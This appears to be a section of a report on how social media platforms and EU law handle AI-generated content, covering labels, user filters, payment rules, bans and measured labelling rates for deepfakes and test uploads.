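In spring 2025, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms. Just over two-thirds explicitly described how they dealt with AI-generated content. Most of these applied their existing rules to it or asked for disclosure. Fewer dealt with payment, and those that did tended to be sites for creative work or sharing knowledge. Platforms' measures differ in whether they change how much AI-generated content people see:

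| Measure | Example | Effect on the amount people see |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Notices on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | None directly |
| User filter | Pinterest's setting for seeing fewer AI pictures | Less for people who turn it on |
| Loss of payment | YouTube's rule on mass-produced videos | Less later, if makers give up |
| No recommendations | Deezer's treatment of AI music | Less for everyone |
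| Ban | Bandcamp's ban on AI music | Less for everyone, if the site can detect it |
| Reporting button | LinkedIn's "Seems Like AI Slop" | Depends on what the site does with the reports |

In October 2025, Pinterest, where people collect pictures for ideas, introduced a setting that reduces AI pictures in subjects that had filled with them, such as beauty and home decor. Pinterest doesn't promise to remove them all. Filters like this suit a disagreement about taste, because people who enjoy the pictures can keep seeing them. But people have to find the setting, and those who don't notice AI pictures won't look for it.

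YouTube rewrote part of its payment policy in July 2025 to make clear that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn advertising money. The rule doesn't mention who or what made them. Withholding the money targets the incentive to make such videos, and if it worked, it would reduce uploads without anyone having to judge each one. In January 2026 Mohan listed "managing AI slop" among the year's priorities and said YouTube would build on its systems against spam and clickbait. Fairplay estimated in April that the top AI slop channels for children were earning more than $4.25 million a year. Outsiders can only estimate such earnings, but if the figure is roughly right, the rule had not cut off the most successful channels.

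Music services have gone further. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or largely with AI. Deezer keeps such tracks but doesn't recommend them.

LinkedIn's button relies on readers to detect AI-generated posts. If 178 of every 1,000 posts are AI-generated and readers make as many mistakes as the LinkedIn users whom Joos and colleagues tested, they would report 77 AI posts and 181 human ones. About 70% of the reports would then be against posts written by people. Readers won't report everything they suspect, and the button is for reporting slop, which a person can also write. LinkedIn would still be unwise to treat a single report as proof.

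Meta has defended treating AI posts like any others. When 404 Media wrote about Facebook's payments for AI images in 2024, the company said it encourages creators to use AI tools for high-quality content and acts against fake engagement whether or not AI is involved. A year later it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. Meta's position is reasonable if people object to bad posts or dishonest posters, since rules against those can ignore whether AI was used. It is much weaker if they object to volume. A rule that lets through one dull post in ten did little harm when each post took an hour to make, but it lets through far more dull posts when a page can make a hundred a day.

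Meta restricts some AI-generated posts. Large platforms have to report their moderation decisions to a European Union database, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's decisions from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned "synthetic media". Nearly all of those posts were removed or shown to fewer people. Without the total number of AI-generated posts, nobody can tell whether the restricted posts are a large share of them.

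### How often the labels appear

Labels are the most common measure, and Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out the largest recent check of them. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to collect 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of their search words were about risky subjects, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five were about AI itself.

Counting labels doesn't show what the platforms missed, so three of the researchers checked a random 500 posts by eye for deepfakes, meaning fake images or videos that could pass for real. They found 43 among the 400 posts collected with the risky search words. The platforms' own systems had labelled only 14 of these, or 33%. With so few deepfakes in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 47%. The annotators counted a post as a deepfake only when they saw clear signs, so both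 they and the platforms probably missed the most convincing fakes.

The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, so the missing labels affected many viewers. Labels were also easy to overlook, since only 60% of Instagram's and 82% of YouTube's were visible on the post itself. Viewers had to open the description to find the rest.

In a second test, on 21 September, the researchers made 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street with ten popular AI tools. They uploaded each file to every platform that accepted it and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%:

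| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% |

This should have been an easy test, because 15 of the 17 files contained hidden marks that identify AI-generated content and the researchers didn't try to remove them. The platforms evidently didn't all check for the same marks. TikTok labelled neither of the files made with OpenAI's tools, while Instagram and X labelled both. Most of the hidden marks were also missing from the copies the researchers downloaded afterwards, so someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may remove its marks without meaning to.

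Labelling seems to be improving. In a similar test earlier in 2026, Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The tests used different AI tools and small numbers of files, but Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to dismiss. In May 2026 YouTube introduced its own detection system, which doesn't rely only on hidden marks, and the share of labelled posts among its newest uploads rose sharply. Because the system can be wrong, creators can remove the labels it adds.

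Even if platforms enforced their labeling rules perfectly, much of what people call slop would not need a label. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to label only realistic AI content, Instagram's requirement doesn't cover still images, and X has no labeling requirement.

### The European Union's labelling duty

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Since the same date, people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake have had to disclose it visibly.

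The second duty exempts individuals acting in a purely personal and non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could cover a large share of social media users. The exemption would apply to a grandmother who posts a fake picture of a flood for her friends, but not to a company that uses one in an advertisement. Someone who posts such pictures all day to earn bonuses from Facebook seems to be acting professionally, although regulators would have to find out who runs the page.

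Platforms have a looser obligation under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to matters such as elections and public health, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so, though they can choose others.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, a deepfake must resemble something that exists or plausibly could. Content that defies nature, such as a picture of a dragon, generally doesn't count. Shrimp Jesus therefore probably needs no label under European law, and neither do the cartoon cats that Reddit users complained about. The lawmakers were trying to prevent deception, and people who are tired of these images aren't deceived by them.

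### Less content or more information

A label tells people that a post is AI-generated but doesn't remove it from their feed. It can help someone scroll past sooner, and on TikTok it slightly reduces likes, which may lead the recommender system to show the post to fewer people. These effects are small and indirect. Bans, demotion and filters directly reduce the amount of AI content people see, and loss of payment may do so over time.

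The two kinds of measure depend on each other, because a platform can't hide what it hasn't identified. Suppose 12 of the 40 posts in someone's feed are AI-generated and the person turns on a filter that relies on labels. If the platform has labelled a third of those 12, the filter removes 4 and leaves 8. At the 61% rate from the upload test, it would remove about 7 and leave about 5. Because the remaining posts have no label, the person may also trust them more than before.

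None of these companies has published a comparison of complaints before and after a change, so there is no good evidence yet that any of the measures reduces complaints. Deezer can show that few of its listeners play AI music, but not that they have become less annoyed about it. Brands have the clearest results, since withdrawing an advertisement removes the source of irritation. McDonald's solved its problem by removing one film, but complaints continued about the next company's film.

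A platform could find out fairly easily by turning on a filter for a random half of its users, adding visible labels for a random half of each group, and counting how often people in all four groups block accounts, report posts or press "not interested". The fairest measure would be complaints per AI-generated post shown, since a filter will reduce the total just by showing people fewer of those posts.
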